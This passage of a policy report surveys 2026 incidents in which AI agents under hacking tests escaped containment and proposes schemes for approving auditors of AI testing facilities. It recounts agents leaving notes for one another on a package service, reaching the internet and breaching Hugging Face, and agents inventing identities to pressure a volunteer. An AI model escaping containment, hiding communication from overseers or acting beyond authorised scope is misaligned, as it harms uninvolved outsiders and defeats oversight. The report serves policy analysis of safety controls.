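# Independent auditors of AI testing facilities: approval, annual certification and conflicts of interest

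## AI testing facilities and the case for outside checks

An AI testing facility is the set of computers, networks, tools, staff and procedures that an organisation uses to test AI systems under restricted conditions. Companies and governments use these facilities to find out, preferably before release, whether a new model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. This testing is itself risky because the testers often switch off safeguards that the public version of the model has. Under independent auditing, an outside examiner approved by a public authority would check the facility against stated criteria each year and certify the result. No government appears to run such a scheme for AI testing facilities. The case for one rests largely on several incidents in 2026 in which models under test reached the real computer systems of people who had nothing to do with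 the test.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In a test of hacking ability, the kind that went wrong in 2026, the staff first set up access to the model. A developer can load its own model, while an outside tester may connect to it with an access key. The staff then add software that lets the model run commands and read the results over many steps, a setup known as an agent. They commonly disable the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests in the public product, to measure what the model can do without them.

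The agent works inside an isolated computer. In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI describes a separate container for each run, a walled-off software environment that behaves like its own machine. A network boundary controls what the containers can reach. OpenAI set this boundary separately from the containers, and its strictness varied with the task. Some tasks had no internet access. For tasks that needed to install software, an internal service with an internet connection supplied the packages, so the containers never had to contact the public internet themselves. Credentials (keys and passwords) determine which services an agent can use, and at OpenAI many runs shared a single credential for the package service.

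In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine. The task's author builds a fictional network around the flag and writes a prompt for the agent. The prompt gives the goal and, if the author is careful, lists the systems in scope. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a contractor that runs such tests for AI companies, describes a scenario in which the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Before a release, Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and a baseline model, and delivers the results in 48 to 72 hours.

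Monitoring systems record the agent's commands and reasoning (together, the transcript) and its network traffic. Staff or another AI model may read these records live or only afterwards. Irregular notes that a hacking test done properly looks like an attack, so ordinary security tools flag most of what the agent is supposed to do.

The facility also includes its staff, such as the engineers who write tasks, the on-call responders who receive alerts, and whoever has the authority to stop a run. When a test ends, the staff shut down the machines, cancel the credentials, store the results and delete the data they no longer need. Deletion matters to an auditor because deleted transcripts can't be reviewed later. One of the 2026 incidents happened in January and was discovered only in August, from stored transcripts.

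The organisation that runs a facility is its operator. Developers run their own facilities, and contractors run others on their behalf. Irregular began in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, and has tested models from at least four large AI companies. It both builds the test environments and assesses the models inside them, which creates an obvious potential conflict of interest. Public bodies also operate facilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and New York State launched a testing programme at Binghamton University in November 2026. The New York programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

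Non-profit evaluators belong on the list too, and they also have security problems. METR (2026), which investigates other organisations' incidents, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its public-facing infrastructure in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Its initial scan also found no evidence that AI agents hacked third parties during its evaluations.

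### What an auditor examines, and on whose authority

People use the phrase "AI audit" for at least three jobs. An audit of a model examines what the model can do and how it behaves. An audit of a developer's safety framework checks whether the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities is adequate and whether the company follows it. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes roughly this role for the verifiers in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. An audit of a facility checks whether the testing site has the containment, monitoring and staffing that its operator claims.

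A leaky facility may still score a model accurately, and a well-run one may test a model that nobody should release. Anthropic's incidents show how easily failures of the facility and failures of the model get mixed up. In July the company judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. After more analysis it concluded that the models had also reasoned with a bias towards carrying on and had acted recklessly. Both judgements can be true, because the internet connection, which a facility audit covers, should have been closed, and the models should have behaved better once they found it open.

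Four parties take part in a facility audit. The operator runs the facility. The technical auditor, an outside person or firm, examines it and reports. An accreditation body, made up of specialists in judging competence, decides whether the auditor can do this kind of work. The approving authority is the public body that decides who may act as an auditor and can withdraw that permission. Official permission to audit, in whatever form, goes here under the general name of approval. The more specific terms are these:

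- Registration is entry on a public list after the auditor has supplied certain information, with little or no test of competence. California's AB 1405 creates a list of this sort for AI auditors, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, and from 2029 nobody may sell the audits it covers without being on it.
- Designation is official recognition that an auditor meets published criteria. An auditor may be free to work without it, as under California's SB 813, which calls the auditors it recognises independent verification organisations.
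- A licence is permission without which the work is unlawful. An expert panel convened by California's governor recommended licensing in November 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.
- Accreditation is a specialist body's formal finding that an auditor or laboratory is competent for a stated kind of work.
- A certificate concerns the facility and not the auditor. It is a dated statement that the facility met stated criteria within a stated scope.

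### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented case began in OpenAI's research environment, where OpenAI was responsible for containment. The boundary between the sealed test machines and the internet failed at the internal package service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving notes for one another on the package service on 12 May and had reached the internet through it by 26 May. An internal team noticed both at about that time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not understand that the agents were communicating.

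On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July agent activity overloaded the package service and it went down. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new work and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again a day later.

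Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, on 16 July, without yet knowing whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. Its investigators made the connection the next day, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July.

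That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. In each incident, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines at Irregular's testing facility had a live connection. Neither company knew of the mismatch, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between them. Anthropic says that measures on both sides could have prevented the incidents, and that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Neither of the two affected organisations it initially reached had noticed anything.

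The review relied on an AI-driven search that missed a set of transcripts. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August while Anthropic was assembling material for an outside investigation by METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

Other Irregular customers had the same problem. According to a statement of 4 August by OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the company on 29 July that OpenAI models had exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name. Meta's case became public in the same week, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the companies all pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. According to a press account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Google's tests took place in May and Google knew about the intrusions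 in July, but it said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google held that the intrusions did not warrant disclosure. Its models had stopped in each case after determining that the systems were real.

Irregular says that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", which is hard to reconcile with its customer Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different one. Irregular does not say how many incidents there were in total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that nothing in Irregular's post "is falsifiable by an outside reader". He has a point, because the post lacks dates, named owners for the fixes and any criterion for checking them independently.

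In the UK institute's case, AI agents went beyond what they were authorised to do, without breaking a technical barrier. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in AISI's own research environment, where internet access was deliberately switched on so that agents could download tools. AISI had authorised the agents to attack a simulated network, but in 10 runs they acted against real people and organisations outside it, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, which a human reviewer refused. AISI was responsible for the set-up, and nobody was watching the runs live. The institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff contained it within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

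### What an outside audit could have found beforehand

Irregular's open connection was the easiest fault to find. An auditor could have tried to reach an outside address from a test machine and compared the result with what the customer had been told. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access paths among the measures that would have helped. The known incidents fall in at least January, April and May, so the fault either persisted or kept coming back. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but that figure counts attacks on outsiders, and an auditor could have seen an open connection without waiting for an attack. However, Irregular builds many environments and runs them at speed, so an auditor who tested only a handful could have missed the faulty ones.

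Any auditor would have learned on the first day that the agents at AISI had open internet access, disabled classifiers and no live monitoring, but might not have objected. AISI says that these configuration choices were common practice, that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. An auditor who used the common practice of early 2026 as the criteria would quite possibly have passed the facility, because that practice was itself out of date.

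An audit would have caught some of the problems in OpenAI's case but might have missed others. The agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about, and no audit is guaranteed to find those. But a review of the network plan would have shown that a package service sat between sealed machines and the internet, and that many runs shared one credential. It is harder to judge whether an audit would have improved the human decisions. An audit in March would have come before all the warnings, but it could have included a drill to see what the on-call staff do when an agent turns up somewhere it should not be and who has the power to stop the run. There is some direct evidence that outsiders can find faults at OpenAI that insiders have missed. In a three-week pilot that started on 21 July, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found several gaps in the company's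 internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. However, they examined the monitoring system, not a whole facility.

Freedman and Hadfield make a different argument for outside checks, which is that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is not quite right about OpenAI, since Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. It fits the Anthropic incidents much better, and Google's silence until a newspaper called is the best example. Both writers have a stake in the remedy. Freedman runs Fathom, the organisation behind the piece's illustration of the bill's sponsors, and Hadfield sat on the California panel that later recommended licensing auditors. An annual audit would only partly meet their complaint,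 because a company can have an incident the week after the auditor leaves, so a duty to report incidents would also be needed.

### No dedicated law so far

At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September titled "Rogue AI", Chris Painter urged policymakers to work from reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). California's recommendations of 18 November, as reported in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), cite dozens of recent cases of models escaping test environments, but the duties they propose apply to companies and their models.

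No known law is dedicated to auditing AI testing facilities, and news coverage from mid-October 2026 onward mentions none. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the statutes of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and MLex (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as one for large developers. California's new register covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it would presumably apply to a testing facility only if some other state law required controls on it. The lack of news coverage is weak evidence that no such law exists, since a clause in a procurement rule or a security regulation could easily go unreported. Based on what is known, a government that wanted certified facilities would have to extend an existing law to cover them or write a new one.

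## Choosing a legal basis for approving auditors

A government that wants certified testing facilities has to decide whether operators must have an audit and who may carry one out. Existing laws and proposals cover all four combinations of these choices. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an auditor but will not vet the auditors. California will keep a list of auditors and bar anyone else from doing certain audits, but it does not require any company to have one. The federal FRONTIER bill would require audits of the largest developers and limit who may do them. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 imposes neither legal requirement, though the companies promised to hire auditors.

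A legislature can describe a competent auditor in the statute and leave companies to find one. It can go further and register, designate or license auditors, or it can rely on voluntary commitments. The more control the state takes, the more its officials need to know about AI auditing before the first audit can happen, and officials with that knowledge are probably about as scarce as auditors.

### A competence standard in the statute

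Illinois took the simplest route with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's rules on frontier AI frameworks, which are the safety frameworks that developers publish. According to the law firm Cooley, the duty applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual gross revenue above $500 million. A company that meets these thresholds later has 90 days to comply.

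Illinois does not check auditors in advance. According to Cooley, they must have appropriate expertise, be free of specified conflicts of interest and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Because nobody approves them, someone might dispute an auditor's competence only later. The state would find that hard because, as DLA Piper points out, no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. This approach costs the state very little. The developer hires the auditor and faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for a repeat.

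The lower tier of the FRONTIER bill works in much the same way. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require a large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to check whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An auditor could satisfy this by having hired the right experts once, and no official would check whether it qualified. The bill is better than the Illinois Act on one point, because a developer that redacts the published report would have to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.

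The federal thresholds also cover a different set of companies. The bill defines a large frontier developer as one that has had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A heavily funded laboratory that sells little would therefore fall under the federal audit duty but not the Illinois one.

A standard of this kind suits a legislature that wants audits to start on a fixed date, without waiting for an agency to learn how to judge auditors. Illinois should have its first audit reports before California has to open its register. The drawback is that weak auditors can meet the standard, which matters a lot for testing facilities. An auditor who doesn't know how to look for a route from a test machine to the internet will probably miss one, and the operator will then hold a certificate that its network is closed when it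 isn't.

### California's register and its voluntary designation

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Auditors supply specified information, pay an annual fee and receive a registration number, which they must include in their advertising. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove an auditor from the registry.

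Registration has the legal force of a licence because unregistered firms may not perform covered audits, but the agency does not test whether applicants are competent to audit. Unregistered firms may still do work outside the definition of a covered audit. According to the digest, accountants who meet certain conditions are also exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, because the California Board of Accountancy already regulates them.

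A register is cheap to run, and fees can pay for it. It suits a state that wants to find out who is selling AI audits, hear complaints and remove the worst firms. It is much less useful to a customer or regulator who wants to know whether a particular firm can examine a test network. Customers may also mistake a registration number for a mark of quality.

SB 813 offers a voluntary designation that is closer to a mark of quality. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria and an application procedure for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. An auditor without the designation can keep working, but from 2029 it must register if it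 carries out covered audits. The Act explicitly does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California.

The Act sets a deadline for the criteria but no date for designating the first IVO. It is also unclear why an auditor would apply. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit done to a standard identified under the Act as relevant, though not conclusive. But this apparently applies whether or not the auditor is an IVO. The designation may still be worth having if insurers, investors or government buyers start to ask for it.

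Designation takes more work from the state than registration. The agency has to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, then report to the Legislature and keep the criteria up to date. Designation suits a government that feels able to judge auditors' competence but would leave companies with nobody to hire if it barred undesignated auditors. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its SB 384 directs officials to study whether an IVO scheme is feasible, according to DLA Piper.

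### Licensing in the federal bill

The upper tier of the FRONTIER bill would apply to very large frontier developers, with more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. They would have to hire a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment, with a report at least every six months. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and risk mitigation are adequate, whereas the annual auditor in the lower tier only checks whether the developer followed its framework. Very large developers would need both the IVO and the annual auditor.

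A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant licences after examining each applicant's methods, staff, subcontractors and independence from the AI industry. An unlicensed auditor could not act as an IVO. It could still do the annual compliance audits and take on parts of an assessment as a subcontractor, with the IVO remaining responsible for the result.

Licensing is slow. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules. Developers would then have to retain an IVO within one year after the department first licensed one with the capacity to accept work. If Congress passed the bill at the end of December 2026 and the department used all of its 180 days, no developer would have to retain an IVO before the middle of 2028. If the department licensed nobody, the duty would never begin. This protects companies from having to hire an IVO when none is available, but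 it also lets a reluctant or understaffed department postpone the whole upper tier indefinitely.

The non-profit Fathom (2026), which developed the IVO model and promotes it, argues for licensing over detailed rules because AI changes faster than legislatures can rewrite test methods. It proposes that legislators set the required outcome, and that licensed verifiers compete over methods and lose their licences if their work proves unreliable. This argument is plausible for judgements about catastrophic risk, where there are no settled methods. It is weaker for much of a facility auditor's work, such as checking whether a sealed machine can reach the internet. That question has a definite answer, and a public list of required checks would cover it without competition over methods.

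Nobody has published a good estimate of what a licensing office would cost. The bill's Republican sponsors plan to give a centre for AI standards at the Commerce Department $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). That centre would develop and test safety rules and monitor the industry, which is a much larger job than licensing auditors, but both offices would need the same few experts.

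A licence suits work where a wrong pass could seriously harm outsiders and where there are enough qualified applicants for the authority to refuse some of them. Facility auditing meets the first condition but probably not yet the second.

### The prospects of the FRONTIER bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a package of AI bills could reach the floor in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 24 November, he was still hoping to pass the legislation before the new Congress convenes on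 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti. A bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

They would start again in a different Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for binding rules on frontier developers, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump, who would have to sign any law, has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

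The bill's treatment of state laws is the part most likely to change. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which states could keep stricter laws and federal law would replace only weaker ones, but a week later there was still no bill text. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would also set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

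A state that wants to certify testing facilities risks having Congress override it. If the ban on new obligations survived in its July form, it could override a state requirement that developers have their own testing facilities audited. A requirement for independent testing contractors might survive, because the ban as reported concerns obligations on developers. No court has decided this question.

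### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act has a designation scheme that works as a licence. As Cooley notes, providers of certain high-risk AI systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements. Many providers may do the check themselves. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, as it does for some biometric systems, only a "notified body" can issue the certificate, though other firms may advise the provider. A national authority designates notified bodies after examining their competence and independence.

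This arrangement comes from EU product safety law, in which notified bodies have long certified goods such as medical devices. A government that already has accreditation bodies and experienced assessors can reuse them. The arrangement works best when assessors have detailed technical standards to apply, so a government would need to write the facility criteria before designating anyone to apply them.

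The Act gives the European Commission a different power over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Because the Commission chooses the examiner for each case, the company cannot choose a lenient one. The Commission would struggle to audit a whole industry every year this way, so the power is better suited to a back-check, a second examination that tests the original auditor's report, or to an investigation after an incident.

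The UK government has tried to build up the profession before regulating it. In September 2025 its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, the British term for such outside checks. It includes a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills needed for assurance work and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The roadmap creates no legal duties, so anyone may offer assurance services and nobody has to buy them. A government with few qualified auditors needs measures like these whatever legal basis it chooses, but they alone will not give auditors access to a facility whose operator does not want an audit.

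### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The plan also provides for board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and the government does not check the auditors.

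The dates came later, after officials met the companies on 3 December. The White House then announced that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, CNA (2026) reports. The companies are also to announce by that day how they will introduce internal controls. They committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

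The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so it may have little to audit against for the first few weeks. The announcement also left 28 days, over Christmas, to find and hire a firm for work that few firms have done. CNA's report of the meeting names no auditor, and none of the six companies appears to have announced one since.

The accord does not specify who audits the auditors, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services and would presumably benefit if the loophole were closed. She is still right about the gap, because a company could hire an inexperienced or friendly auditor and meet the literal terms of its promise.

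Voluntary commitments cost the state almost nothing and can take effect within weeks. They suit a government that cannot pass a law soon, or one that wants to see how audits work before it writes rules for them. Officials learn little from the audits, however, if companies don't publish the results.

### Whether any of these measures reaches a testing facility

Nearly all of these measures regulate the company that trained the model, and an auditor has access to the testing site only through that company. In Illinois, the audit covers compliance with the rules on frontier AI frameworks. Cooley lists what a framework must address, including the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the use of outside evaluators and the risk that models used internally will circumvent oversight. The list does not mention test containment. A company could satisfy every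 item and still have test machines with an open internet connection, and the auditor could correctly report that it had complied.

An Illinois auditor who wanted to look further could argue that the report must assess the developer's "internal controls". DLA Piper observes that the Act does not define this term, and its ordinary meaning includes the barriers that isolate a test network. A developer that preferred a narrow audit would reply that the passage refers only to controls for carrying out the framework. That reply would probably succeed if the framework did not cover testing.

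Under California's SB 813, an audit counts as a covered audit if the controls it examines for an AI system are "necessary for compliance with state law". Another California law requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer commits in its framework to running hacking tests in sealed networks, the controls that seal those networks are arguably necessary for compliance, so an audit of them would be covered. Without that commitment, the same audit would not be covered. If AB 1405 uses the term in the same sense, whether the facility's auditor has to register would depend on how the developer wrote its framework.

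The definition does not specify who must have implemented the controls, so a contractor's network could count. The criteria for designating IVOs, however, concern "an AI system or model in operation". An agency could read that to include a model running in a test, but the phrase more naturally describes a product in use.

The FRONTIER bill comes closer than the state laws to covering testing contractors. The annual auditor would have to assess the internal controls for implementing the framework "by the developer, its employees, and its contractors". This would let the auditor ask whether the developer makes its testing contractor follow the framework, but would not clearly let the auditor inspect the contractor's site. The licensed IVO would have a right of access to systems, records and staff, but the duty to grant it falls on the developer, which can only give access to what it controls.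 A contractor that has trained no frontier model is not a "frontier developer" and would have no duties under these provisions. If the bill had been in force in 2026, an auditor seeking to enter Irregular's facility would have had to rely on whatever inspection rights Anthropic had written into the contract.

The IVO's assessment may also not cover a model being tested at a contractor's site. The bill extends the assessment to risks from a developer's "internal use" of its models as well as from their release, but its definitions do not make clear whether a test counts as internal use. Under the bill, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". A model at a contractor's site is therefore not deployed, and it is hard to call its use there internal.

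The bill also focuses on catastrophic risks, meaning risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These can include a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control, so an IVO would have good reason to examine how hacking tests are contained. But none of the known incidents of 2026 came close to harm on that scale, and an IVO could decide that an open connection at one facility was too minor to threaten it.

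Lieu's other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows how easily a drafter can leave testing out. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents, but only those that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside such a test. The EU's AI Act similarly does not generally apply to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. It does require the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the infrastructure they run on, but that duty is about keeping attackers out.

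The White House accord has the most relevant wording. Under it, the companies' internal controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is a fair description of what went wrong at OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular. This promise, too, binds only the six signatories, and only morally. A signatory could extend it to contractors by contract, but the published commitments do not require that.

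A law written for facilities could close these gaps in two ways. It could put the duty on the operator, meaning anyone who runs a site where frontier models operate with their safeguards switched off. This would treat developers, contractors, non-profits and public institutes alike, but a government can't easily enforce it against a site abroad, which could be a problem with Irregular, an Israeli start-up. Or the law could forbid developers to test such models, or to give outsiders access for testing, except at facilities with a current certificate. This requirement would apply wherever the testing took place, and a legislature could add it to the Illinois Act or the FRONTIER bill without redesigning either. It would not cover tests of models whose weights anyone can download, because the tester doesn't need the developer to provide access.

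A government starting now would do best to combine parts of several of these schemes, by designating auditors against published criteria and setting a date from which facilities need an audit. This would get the work started and show customers which auditors the state considers competent. Requiring a licence would probably leave too few auditors to do the work in the first years, and a bare register would approve people who can't do it. The government could turn the designation into a licence once enough auditors held it.

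### The measures compared

| Measure | Status and dates | What the state checks | What an unapproved auditor may do | Reach to a testing facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force 1 January 2027; annual audits from 1 January 2028 | Nothing in advance; the statute sets a short competence standard | There is no approval; anyone who meets the standard may audit | Only as far as the developer's framework covers testing; contractors have no duty of their own |
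| California AB 1405 | Enacted 9 September 2026; register and ban from 1 January 2029 | Required information and fee | Only work outside the definition of a covered audit | Only where state law makes the facility's controls necessary |
| California SB 813 | Enacted 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Expertise, methods, staff and independence | Everything, subject to AB 1405 | As for AB 1405; no company has to hire an IVO |
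| FRONTIER bill, annual audit | Introduced 23 July 2026; not law by early December; would start one year after enactment | Nothing in advance; the bill sets a competence standard | There is no approval; anyone who meets the standard may audit | Through the framework, including how contractors follow it; no clear right to enter a contractor's site |
| FRONTIER bill, ongoing assessment | As above; would start one year after the first licence to an IVO with capacity | Methods, staff, subcontractors and independence | Annual audits and subcontracted parts of an assessment | Probably the developer's own facility; a contractor's only through the developer |
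| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Enacted | Competence and independence | Advise, but not certify | No; they assess products |
| EU AI Act, Commission experts | Enacted | The Commission chooses the expert | Nothing under this power | Not directly; they evaluate models |
| UK assurance roadmap | Policy paper, September 2025 | Nothing | Everything | Only if the operator agrees |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; auditors due by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Nothing | Everything | Its wording fits the 2026 incidents, but it is voluntary and contractors have not signed |

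## Assessing an applicant and granting approval

A full procedure for designating auditors against published criteria has eight stages: application, document review, a check of the applicant's people and methods, a practical test, security vetting, a decision, conditions and renewal. No known law prescribes all eight for auditors of AI testing facilities. California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER bill list what an applicant must submit but leave most of the assessment to later rules. The most useful model for what they leave open is a US Defense Department programme that has approved about a hundred firms to inspect other companies' computer networks, and whose early mistakes are on the public record.

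### How the Defense Department approves its assessors

The US Department of Defense's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks whether contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. At its second level, contractors with the more important information need an outside firm to assess them against 110 security requirements every three years. A non-profit called the Cyber AB approves these firms under a contract that costs the department nothing.

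According to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025), a firm must meet 12 requirements, ten of which the Cyber AB handles. The firm applies, pays a fee, and passes reviews of its finances and of foreign ownership or influence. It attends an interview, signs an agreement and a code of conduct, pays a second fee, and proves it has insurance. It also sets up an appeals process for the companies it will assess, and hires or contracts a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. The application fee is $6,000, according to The Cyber AB's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization*.

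The department handles the other two requirements. It runs its own background check on people associated with the firm, and its assessors test the firm's network against the same 110 requirements the firm will later apply to others. A firm fails if it misses any of the 110. This test can take months. In August 2022 the department told one applicant that its assessment would start in December, and in late January it sent the final results, which listed 23 unmet requirements. The applicant asked to appeal, but the department had no formal appeals process until November 2023.

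Firms can start work before they have full accreditation. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Accreditation Body*, the accreditation body has 24 months from the department's approval to comply fully with ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for such bodies. Until then it may "authorize" firms, each of which then has 27 months to comply with ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. A firm's continuing duties under eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* include putting at least two certified assessors on each team and having another certified assessor from outside the team check the quality of the work. The firm must also keep its records for six years and report changes in foreign ownership or influence within 15 business days.

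Conflict-of-interest rules also bar anyone from helping to assess a contractor if they advised it on preparing for an assessment in the previous three years. Staff and directors who leave the accreditation body must stay out of the programme for a year.

The supply of firms has grown slowly. The programme had 48 authorised firms in September 2023 and 92 in December 2025. By May 2026 it had 103 (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). About 80,000 contractors need second-level certification (Smith, 2026, *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*). If each contractor needed an outside assessment every three years, each of the 103 firms would have to do about 260 a year.

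The department expected demand to build up gradually. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) reports the department's estimates as 135 outside assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth, apparently only for medium and large contractors. Even so, Gotthelf's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted In The New GAO Report* (2026) explains that the Government Accountability Office found the department had not documented what it would do if there were too few assessors.

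On 13 July 2026 the department paused the programme's second phase, which would have brought outside assessments into many more contracts from 10 November, and it formalised the pause in September. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey in which about 22% of contractors had delayed certification or significantly slowed their efforts. In late October a task force outlined changes to the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Firms that had paid to become assessors were left waiting for much of the work they had expected. An AI authority that wants firms to invest in gaining its approval should set the date when audits become compulsory and keep to it.

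### What the Inspector General found

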